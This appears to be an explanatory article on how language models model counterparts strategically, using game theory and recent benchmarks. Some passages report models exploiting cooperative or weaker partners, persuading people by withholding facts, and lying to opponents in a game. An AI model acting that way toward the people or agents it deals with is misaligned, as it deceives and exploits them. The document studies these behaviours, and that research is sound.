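# When AI systems begin to model their counterparts strategically, and what that does to cooperation

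## What does it mean for an AI system to model its counterpart strategically?

Strategic modelling means using a model of another agent's beliefs and incentives to choose one's own action. The other agent, human or artificial, is called the counterpart. People do this when they bargain or play cards. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now act for people in settings where the same skill is useful. Researchers study how much of this skill the models have and how it affects cooperation between agents whose interests only partly agree.

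Two hospitals, Hill and Lake, are in a town where surgical gloves are scarce. Each uses an AI purchasing agent to place its weekly order, and both agents buy from the same wholesaler. If both order only what their wards need, there are enough gloves for both hospitals and the price stays stable. If only one over-orders, its hospital stocks up and the other runs short. If both over-order, the price jumps and neither gets much. The agents can see each other's past orders and exchange messages, and they have settled into ordering only what they need. Then Hill upgrades its agent, and the new one can predict fairly well what Lake's agent will do. This could preserve the restraint or end it. Hill's agent has a reason to hold back if it predicts that Lake's agent would retaliate, but a reason to over-order if it predicts that Lake's agent would tolerate it.

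The hospitals are invented, but the arrangement is plausible. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents haggled in plain language without consulting the employees. In the one market whose trades counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

### The game underneath

Game theorists have a standard form for the hospitals' problem, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (here, to order what the wards need) or to defect (to over-order). Hill's payoff comes first in each cell:

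| | Lake cooperates | Lake defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hill cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Hill defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are expected to do. If Lake cooperates, Hill gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Lake defects, Hill gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting is Hill's best response whatever Lake does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each hospital 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Games in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

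In a single round, oddly, Hill's agent has no use for a model of Lake's. Whatever it predicts, it defects.

Repetition changes this, because a player can now base each move on the other's earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. Two grim-trigger players will keep cooperating, and neither gains by deviating alone if another round is likely enough. A set of strategies with these two properties is called a cooperative equilibrium. Endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

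The best strategy for Hill's agent now depends heavily on who its counterpart is. Suppose each round has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts three and a third rounds on average. Lake's agent has never defected. It may be a grim-trigger player or it may cooperate unconditionally, and the two look alike until somebody defects. If Hill's agent keeps cooperating, it can expect 10 points in either case. If it defects from now on, it can expect 16.7 points against an unconditional cooperator and 7.3 against a grim-trigger player. Defecting therefore has the higher expected score if Hill's agent puts the chance of an unconditional cooperator above two in seven, or about 29 percent. Near that threshold, a small change in its estimate can switch its best strategy from cooperating every round to never cooperating again.

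Something close to this happened in an experiment reported in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which used the same payoffs and the same 70 percent. The player was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model (a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers), and one of its partners was a program that always cooperated. In one thirty-round game, the model cooperated for the first seven rounds and defected in all the rest. Across fifty such games, the probability it assigned to the correct description of its partner rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98.

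### Five abilities under one name

"Modelling the counterpart" can mean at least five things, and people often run them together. With the gloves, they look like this:

1. Tracking a belief. Hill's agent registers that Lake's agent still expects Friday's delivery, although the wholesaler has moved it to Monday.
2. Inferring an incentive. It works out from past orders that Lake's agent minds running out more than it minds overpaying.
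3. Predicting an action. It forecasts that Lake's agent will order 400 boxes next week.
4. Best-responding to the prediction. It picks the order that pays Hill most if Lake's agent does order 400.
5. Acting so as to change what the other believes or does. It holds back for three weeks so that Lake's agent comes to expect restraint and trims its own orders.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term covers tracking, inferring and predicting, though the classic false-belief tests mainly examine tracking. Strategic modelling begins when an agent uses its predictions to choose its own actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) defines a belief as a probability distribution over the things a player cannot see, such as the opponent's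 strategy. For most purposes, this definition is enough without a fuller philosophical account of belief.

Language models often have one of these abilities without the rest. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind. According to the definitions quoted in *DialToM* (2026), a later benchmark, the literal kind is "the ability to predict the behavior of others", and the functional kind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games with very simple partners, and found that a model could do well at either kind while doing poorly at the other.

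*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must act in an environment, found a larger gap. On its hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45 percent on questions about who believed what, but none could complete any of the tasks reliably over repeated runs. However, an agent can fail such a task for many reasons besides not using what it knows about its partner.

Sobotka and colleagues separate prediction from response more cleanly. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent who mixed the actions in fixed proportions. Just before each choice, they used a simple statistical readout, fitted beforehand, to extract an estimate of those proportions from the model's internal activations. A best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's choices covered only about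 a third of the distance between random and optimal play.

The estimate read from the activations is weak evidence of sophisticated inference inside the network, because the opponent's proportions are close to a plain count of past moves, and a readout fitted to the raw history did nearly as well as one fitted to the activations. But the estimates the models gave in words, when asked, would also have supported better play than the models managed, so the gap between predicting and responding doesn't depend on the readout.

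Conversely, a system can play well with hardly any model of its partner. Against a partner who chose at random, the DeepSeek model in Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube's experiment named the right type of partner only 26 percent of the time after reasoning, yet it gave the optimal action a probability of 0.87. Constant defection is optimal against a random partner, and this model tended to defect when it was unsure. Likewise, a purchasing agent that over-orders every week would look shrewd when paired with a careless partner, without understanding anything about that partner.

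Changing the counterpart's mind is harder to define. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use the term planning theory of mind for inferring what someone believes and wants in order to change what they do. In their follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader tried to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target was at first a bot that responded only to information relevant to its assigned values. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

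When the researchers replaced the bot with people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's knowledge and values. Unlike the bot, people respond to rhetoric. This evidence, from one 2025 system, therefore suggests that persuading a counterpart does not show that an agent has a model of it.

An AI system can influence how its counterpart learns as well as its individual decisions. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b-it, on repeated games. When both players learned to raise their own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, they ended in mutual defection. The researchers then made one player a "shaper". Its partner still learned after every twenty-round episode, but the shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for the habits its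 partner had picked up along the way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered its partner into play that it could exploit. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating on the riskier option, it made both better off, so the effect of shaping depends on the game's incentives.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Hill's agent expects Lake's agent to hold back. This is a first-order belief, a belief about what the counterpart will do. If Hill's agent also thinks that Lake's agent expects Hill to hold back, it has a second-order belief, a belief about what the counterpart believes. Further layers are possible.

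Second-order beliefs can wreck an arrangement that both sides would like to keep. Suppose Hill's agent has no wish to over-order but comes to think that Lake's agent suspects it of planning to. It should then expect Lake's agent to stock up as a precaution, and should stock up first. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, point to this sort of danger when they argue that deciding whether to model another mind, and how deeply, is a skill separate from doing it correctly. An agent that stays shallow may miss malicious intent; one that digs too deep into a cooperative partner may find harm that isn't there. (Numbering differs between fields. Wagner and colleagues start at minus one, for an agent that considers only its own behaviour.)

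The usual way to count the layers of strategic reasoning behind a choice comes from a guessing game. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player gives no thought to the others and might pick at random, which averages 50, or pick 50 because it is the midpoint. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and names 22.2. In general, a level-k player best-responds to players at level k − 1, which in this game means guessing 50 × (2/3)^k. The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium because whenever the highest guess is above 0, whoever made it could improve their chances by going lower.

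People stop well short of that. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks. With the two-thirds rule, nobody guessed 0 in the first round and the average was 36.7. Almost half the guesses fell near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth went deeper. Players do best by reasoning one step further than the others, and those who reason much further are likely to lose. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so the level-2 guess of 22.2 would have come closer than level 1 (33.3) or level 3 (14.8), and much closer than 0.

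This also means that the level inferred from someone's choice is not quite a measure of how deeply they can think. Someone who can reason ten steps but expects everyone else to stop at one will name 22. Nagel's players named lower numbers over four rounds, but their most common depth, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. They were adjusting to experience, which can look like deeper reasoning.

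### Three meanings of "threshold"

Claims that AI systems are about to cross some threshold in modelling others can mean three quite different things.

One is a sudden rise in the ability itself. In the best-known example, which Wagner and colleagues recount, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed in 2023 that theory of mind had emerged in language models after GPT-3, much as it does in children. Other researchers disputed his interpretation of the results, and some found that small changes to the test stories affected how well the models did.

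"Threshold" can also mean a depth of reasoning at which play in a given game changes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a small version of the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. A trusting level-0 player names $5. A level-1 player's best response is $4, which earns $6. A level-2 player responds to $4 with $3, and a level-3 player responds to $3 with $2, after which further reasoning doesn't change the choice. Two level-0 players receive $5 each, while two level-3 players receive $2 each.

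In a single prisoner's dilemma, every level of reasoning from 1 upwards defects, so the whole change comes at the first step. The depth at which reasoning becomes dangerous to cooperation therefore depends on the game. Behaviour can also change suddenly while ability improves gradually. If Hill's agent grew more confident about Lake's agent by one percentage point a month, its orders would still flip in the month when its confidence passed two in seven.

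The remaining meaning is an advantage over a particular partner. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that one reason to measure reasoning depth is that a more sophisticated agent can exploit a less sophisticated one. An agent can gain this advantage without changing. Suppose Lake moves its purchasing to a cheaper model to save money. Hill's agent is still the same program with the same instructions, and would get the same score on any test taken alone, but it can now out-think Lake's agent, which it could not do before the switch.

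*Project Deal* comes close to showing this with real goods. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, sold goods for an average of $18.63 to other Opus agents and $24.18 to agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Those averages cover different goods, so part of the gap may be chance. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. These results don't show whether Opus did this by predicting its counterpart. For one lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent simply opened at $60, while the Haiku agent had opened at $40. The people with the weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as the fair middle, participants rated the Haiku deals 4.06 and the Opus deals 4.05.

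## Can language models track what another agent believes and wants?

Most early tests of theory of mind in language models came from a test that psychologists designed for young children. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who answers from their own knowledge says the box. Sally must not see the move, because then her belief would match the facts, and a child who ignored her belief would still get the answer right.

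Another version uses a misleading container. The child learns that a crayon box holds sweets, then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside would expect it to hold.

Kosinski's 2023 claim that theory of mind had emerged in language models rested on written versions of both tests. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. When the sentence was about what she sees on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 percent. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the version published in 2024, to rule out memorised answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*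 (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a detail or two in stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model assigned a 95 percent probability to Sam believing the bag held chocolate even when it was transparent, 98 percent when she could not read, and 87 percent when she had filled and labeled the bag herself. In a story like Sally's, where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 percent probability to Mark himself believing the cat was still in the basket. Spacing also seemed to matter. An early draft of the paper reported an additional error, which Ullman traced to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag".

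Ullman argues that a few failures should outweigh many successes. He compares the model to a machine that answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would score the machine at 99 percent for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the method.

This is a good argument against GPT-3.5, but the altered stories test more than reasoning about minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model can miss that and still reason correctly about Sam's beliefs once it knows what Sam saw. People sometimes fail altered versions too. Hu and colleagues report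 that in a wider set of tests by Strachan and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

Models of that period still failed on harder stories. Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects, then searched for the ones that were hardest for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 9 percent on these stories and Llama 3.1 70B scored zero. These are worst-case figures because the search selected stories that models got wrong. Training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

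### How a model can pass without a special faculty for minds

Sahin and colleagues studied how two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, pass the classic test. They gave each model pairs of closely matched stories that differed in whether a character watched an object move or looked away. They then copied the output of a single attention head (a small component that carries information from one part of the text to another) from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted.

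Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. Heads in the middle layers detected when someone's belief was out of date, and heads in later layers then retrieved the old or new location accordingly.

Mostly the same middle-layer heads played this role in stories about photographs, where a picture shows an object in its old place, and even in a few lines of Python, where a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. In Qwen, the researchers could change the answers to belief questions with a signal measured only on photograph stories, and it worked slightly better than the signal from the belief stories. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph stories, the code signal had only 23 percent of the photograph signal's effect.

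So these two models pass a test of mind-reading partly by detecting outdated information, whether a person or a thing holds it. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the models also do something specific to beliefs. Detecting outdated information would be enough for Hill's purchasing agent to recognize that Lake's agent still expects Friday's delivery, but would not help it work out how much Lake's agent minds running short.

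### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Tests of this kind have a more basic problem. They are meant to measure an ability that people use when they deal with each other, but they only collect answers to questions about third parties. People who can answer such questions can usually act on what they know. Someone who can tell you that their opponent always plays rock, for example, will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume the same of a language model. They therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, which is the ability to answer questions about other agents, from functional theory of mind, which is the ability to use that understanding when interacting with them.

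They measure the literal kind by the share of a partner's moves that a model predicts correctly, and the functional kind by regret, which is how many fewer points the model earns than the best response to that partner would. In their simplest experiment, models played a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win was worth one point, a tie zero, and a loss minus one. A player who picks at random therefore averages zero points per round, one fewer than a player who always makes the winning move.

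| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as if it had chosen its own at random. It would have lost about 0.05 points per round if it had acted on its predictions. Mixing the three moves evenly is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it, but it gains nothing on average against an opponent who only plays rock.

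Better predictions would not have fixed this. Riemer and colleagues gave a later model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's next move, and it still lost about three times as much per round as the learning program, which was not given that information. The long record of past rounds in the prompt seems to be part of the problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when the model was given its partner's next move and instructed to maximise reward, deleting that record cut its losses by almost three quarters.

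The DeepSeek model, a small reasoning model, shows the opposite pattern against a partner who never changed. Its play was close to perfect, although more than a third of its stated predictions were wrong. Against a tit-for-tat style partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89 percent of moves correctly but lost 4.8 points per round, while the learning program lost 0.25. This is the more worrying result for cooperation. A tit-for-tat player's next move depends on one's own last move, so a model can easily predict that move and still play badly if it doesn't notice that its own choices are producing it.

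### Is there a theory behind the answers?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, treat a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply across different situations, and give consistent results whether one reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states.

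Researchers tested GPT-4o on a scenario in which a character called Jason stands next to a box, with a basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is inside them and likes or dislikes each fruit, and the model has to predict which container he will open. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule-based model of human judgment that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. But those rules give "box" as the answer in 85 percent of cases, so a model that always answered "box" would also agree with them most of the time.

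The researchers then changed the setting. Jason became a visitor at a film festival, choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and action and romance replaced apples and oranges. Every case in the first setting has an exact counterpart in the second, so if one causal model produced both sets of answers, their correlation should be near 1. For predicted actions, it was 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his actions, its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18).

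Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred from an action and tested whether it would then predict that action. The model's answers only had to be consistent with each other, not human-like, but they were not reliably consistent in either world.

The action result is open to some doubt. Waiting an extra hour and a half for a film is arguably a bigger sacrifice than crossing a room for an orange, so a sensible forecaster might answer the two versions differently. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that the change from effort to time explains part of the drop. They also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The failure of self-consistency is harder to attribute to the change between versions, because it appears within each world. The weakness on desires matters more here than the strength on beliefs, because a bargaining partner's beliefs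 are often plain from the situation, but the partner has reason to hide its priorities.

### Tests in which the model has to do something

MindGames, the persuasion task from Moore and colleagues, makes finding out what someone wants part of the job. The three policy proposals come with nine facts between them. Two of those facts, if the target learns them, will win it over to the persuader's choice. Two others will send it to a rival proposal, so a persuader who discloses everything loses. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

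(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding every harmful fact. The bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts are among the remaining seven. The product peaks at about 7.5 percent, with six facts. The persuader can do much better only by knowing what the target knows and values.

The target is a bot that truthfully answers questions about what it knows and wants but volunteers nothing. In the original 2025 experiment, 124 people and OpenAI's o1-preview played as persuaders. When they had to discover the target's knowledge and preferences by asking, people won 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview. When the screen displayed this information, o1-preview won 78 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for people.

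o1-preview was much better than people at calculating what to reveal, but worse at finding out what it needed to know for the calculation. On its first turn it typically revealed two or more facts, while people revealed one about half the time and asked more questions. A hint that asking might be useful did not improve its results. But when the researchers replaced free conversation with a choice on each turn between revealing something and asking something, it won 80 percent of its games, though it played only 20. o1-preview seems to have been able to find out what it needed, but seldom tried to in free conversation.

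In the follow-up, o3 scored 6 percent when it had to ask questions, which was no better than chance, while people scored 29 percent. With human targets playing assigned roles, o3 asked fewer than one question in every two games on average but still won 51 percent. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2 percent of those games. They suggest that o3 has an associative theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour, while people also have a causal one. They add that poor multi-step planning, or the oddness of a partner who volunteers nothing, could produce the same scores. Such a partner is unusual in ordinary conversation, but a purchasing agent negotiating during a shortage might behave in much the same way.

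*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turned the false-belief story into a game that the model plays with a teammate against two opponents. Everyone starts in a room where players put objects into containers and move them around, and some players leave along the way. At the end, one player will have to name what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns their team a point. Before that, the model can tell another player something or ask them something, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without penalty. Suppose the teammate saw a ball go into the box and left before someone swapped it for a banana. If the teammate has to answer, the model should tell them about the swap. If nothing changed after they left, telling them what is in the box wastes half a point.

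Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from AI alignment chat groups. Guessing between the two plausible actions gives 50 percent on each task. In the hardest setting, models had to name their action immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98 percent at telling a teammate who knew the contents from one with an outdated belief, and 98 percent when the outdated belief might still happen to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 percent on the first task but only 60 percent on the second, which requires keeping the belief and the fact apart. Ackerman says models older than GPT-5 failed every task in this setting, which slightly overstates the result, since GPT-4o scored 90 percent on the first task.

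The models had more trouble modelling themselves. In some scenarios the model had left the room while others stayed behind, so it could not be sure what the container held, and the correct move was to ask its teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance. GPT-5.2-chat and Opus 4.6 both scored exactly 50 percent, which is what a player gets by passing every time.

The scoring of this task is questionable, though. Asking deducts half a point but guarantees a full one, for a net gain of half a point. Passing and naming the last object seen earns a full point if nobody has touched the container. So asking is better only if the contents have probably changed, and the stories give no reason to think so. A model that passed may have made a reasonable bet. Better evidence of a weakness comes from a control in which Ackerman asked whether the model knew for certain what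 was in the container. Six models averaged 62 percent on that question, and 95 percent on the same question about their teammate.

With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on everything, and several reached human level on the self-knowledge task. They also got better at withholding unnecessary information. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 told its teammate about an orange that the teammate had watched go into the bag, but with reasoning it recognized that the teammate already knew and passed. Reasoning models were also more willing to lie to opponents and better at choosing when a lie would help them. The newest releases in the test, Anthropic's 4.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Google's 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors.

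To test whether models were tracking who believed what, Ackerman made the stories harder in two ways. Models that answered without reasoning showed small and inconsistent effects when irrelevant events were added, but they performed worse when the added events changed what somebody knew or believed. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were updating some record of each player's beliefs, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that long stories merely confuse them.

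The controls also reproduce Riemer and colleagues' gap on newer models. The six models were right 99.7 percent of the time when asked directly what a misinformed teammate believed. But the group of seven capable models they came from averaged only 64 percent when they had to act on whether a teammate's belief was true or false. When Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew, that average rose to 97 percent. The list helped most of the weakest models very little, so turning beliefs into a good move is a separate ability.

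Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Gong and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy on question-and-answer tests of theory of mind tended to fall as the written reasoning grew longer, and in which o3 and o4-mini did worse when pushed to reason more. This is compatible with Ackerman's finding, because Ackerman compared reasoning with no reasoning at all. Even in that study, irrelevant events sometimes misled reasoning models, though they barely affected the other models.

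### Does it matter whether the theory is human-like?

One reply to much of this is that if a system predicts people well, it shouldn't matter whether it has a causal theory of their minds. Riemer and colleagues take roughly this view, although they criticize existing tests. A model might rely on a cue that always accompanies what its partner is really considering, and its predictions would be just as accurate. They would define the ability by the problem it solves, regardless of how the model works internally.

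For the two hospitals, this seems mostly right. Lake loses the same gloves whether Hill's agent anticipated its order through deep insight or through a habit picked up in training. The structure of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on whether a player's understanding is human-like.

But accurately predicting a partner's next move is not enough either. A grim-trigger player and an unconditional cooperator behave the same way until somebody defects, so a forecaster that has learned only "Lake orders what it needs" can be right every week without knowing which type Lake is. To decide whether to over-order, Hill's agent needs at least a rough causal model of how its partner responds, though that model could be quite unlike a person's.

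The most useful evidence on strategic interaction therefore comes from games in which partners differ in how they respond and researchers measure both a model's predictions and how far its choices fall short of the best response. Evidence about mechanisms is also useful, because it helps show whether a model will still play well when the partner or setting changes. GPT-4o's predictions about Jason largely did not hold up under such a change.

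So far, researchers have rarely combined the two kinds of evidence. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2024) read a character's belief and the true state of the world separately from the activations of two small models, and changed the models' answers by altering those activations. The obvious next experiment is to alter what a model represents about its partner's beliefs during a game, without asking it about beliefs, and see whether its moves change. As of October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues knew of no one who had done this.

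## How many steps ahead do language models reason about an opponent?

Researchers cannot directly observe the depth, or level, of a player's reasoning, so they infer it from the player's actions. This works only if players at different levels act differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at level 1 and above all make the same choice, as do players at level 3 and above in the small traveller's dilemma, so researchers cannot distinguish between those levels.

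In some games, the same actions recur as players reason more steps ahead. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items. If the claims fit within the pool, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose the pool is ten boxes of gloves, and a level-0 player claims seven without considering the opponent. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three, and so claims seven. Someone who claims seven may have ignored the opponent or thought two, four or six steps ahead, and we can't tell which from the claim. Earlier researchers had nonetheless used a negotiation game of this kind to measure depth of reasoning in language models.

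Zhang and Sarkar require a game to be level-k distinguishable. Starting from the level-0 action, each level's action is the best response to the action of the level below. The game can measure depth up to level K only if the actions for levels 0 to K are all different. Every game with a finite list of actions has a maximum depth it can measure, because the sequence must eventually repeat an action.

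### A game built to reveal depth

In Zhang and Sarkar's Ring 11–20 game, five players sit in a ring and each names a whole number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they name, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number, and another 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 20. A level-k player expects both neighbours to play at level k − 1.

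| Level | Number expected from both neighbours | Best response | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |

For the first three levels, the best response is to go 3 lower and collect the larger bonus. At level 4, the player expects both neighbours to name 11, so going down to 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18. Naming 20 would earn 20 with no bonus, but the best response is 18, which earns 21 with the smaller bonus. Going 3 lower also stops being the best response at level 7. At level 10 the best response is 20 again, so the game can measure depths from 0 to 9.

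The jumps guard against a model simply extending the pattern. A model that did this after 20, 17, 14 and 11 would continue with 8, 5 and 2, none of which is the best response at any level.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three well-known games, which lack this safeguard. In the modified 11–20 game, two players name numbers from 50 to 70 and earn a large bonus for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent, so the best responses run 70, 68, 66 and so on. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 12, so each level bids one more than the level below. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 20 and receive it if the demands are compatible. Otherwise, the lower demand earns 80 percent of its value and the higher one earns nothing. The best responses fall from 20 to 11 in steps of one, then drop to 9, because accepting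 the 9 left by a demand of 11 earns more than undercutting it with 10. In all three games, a model could work out the first step and repeat it for nearly every later level without reasoning about the opponent.

### Told the opponent's level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, from August 2026, covered four models and opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct reply required reasoning 1 to 10 steps ahead. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct actions, first with the level stated and then with the level inferred from the least noisy histories.

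| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

Each cell combines 20 repetitions at each depth. The repetitions share a prompt and tend to give the same result, so the margins of error are typically about four times as wide as they would be for independent trials.

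When the prompt gave the level, three of the models were usually right. Qwen and DeepSeek did about as well in the ring as elsewhere, which suggests they reasoned step by step rather than just extending a pattern. Gemma did worse in the ring and tended to fail at depths 9 and 10.

Sonnet 4.6 hit the target level exactly only about half the time, but it was within one level in 91 to 100 percent of trials. Beyond depth 4 it usually played one level too shallow because its written reasoning was one step short. The steps it did write were correct, and its action matched its written prediction.

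Sonnet's error may come from a change in the prompt rather than a limit on how deeply it can reason. Up to target depth 4, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary language, for example as a moderately sophisticated thinker who takes the player for a basic strategist. From depth 5, where the error begins, the prompt gave the opponent a level number and a general definition of levels. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. Since the error stayed at one level instead of growing, a miscount caused by the new wording seems at least as likely as a limit on reasoning depth.

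Scores are much lower when models have to infer an opponent's level from its play, at 10 to 18 percent in the auction and under 3 percent in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are far less accurate in this case, but part of the drop probably comes from the scoring.

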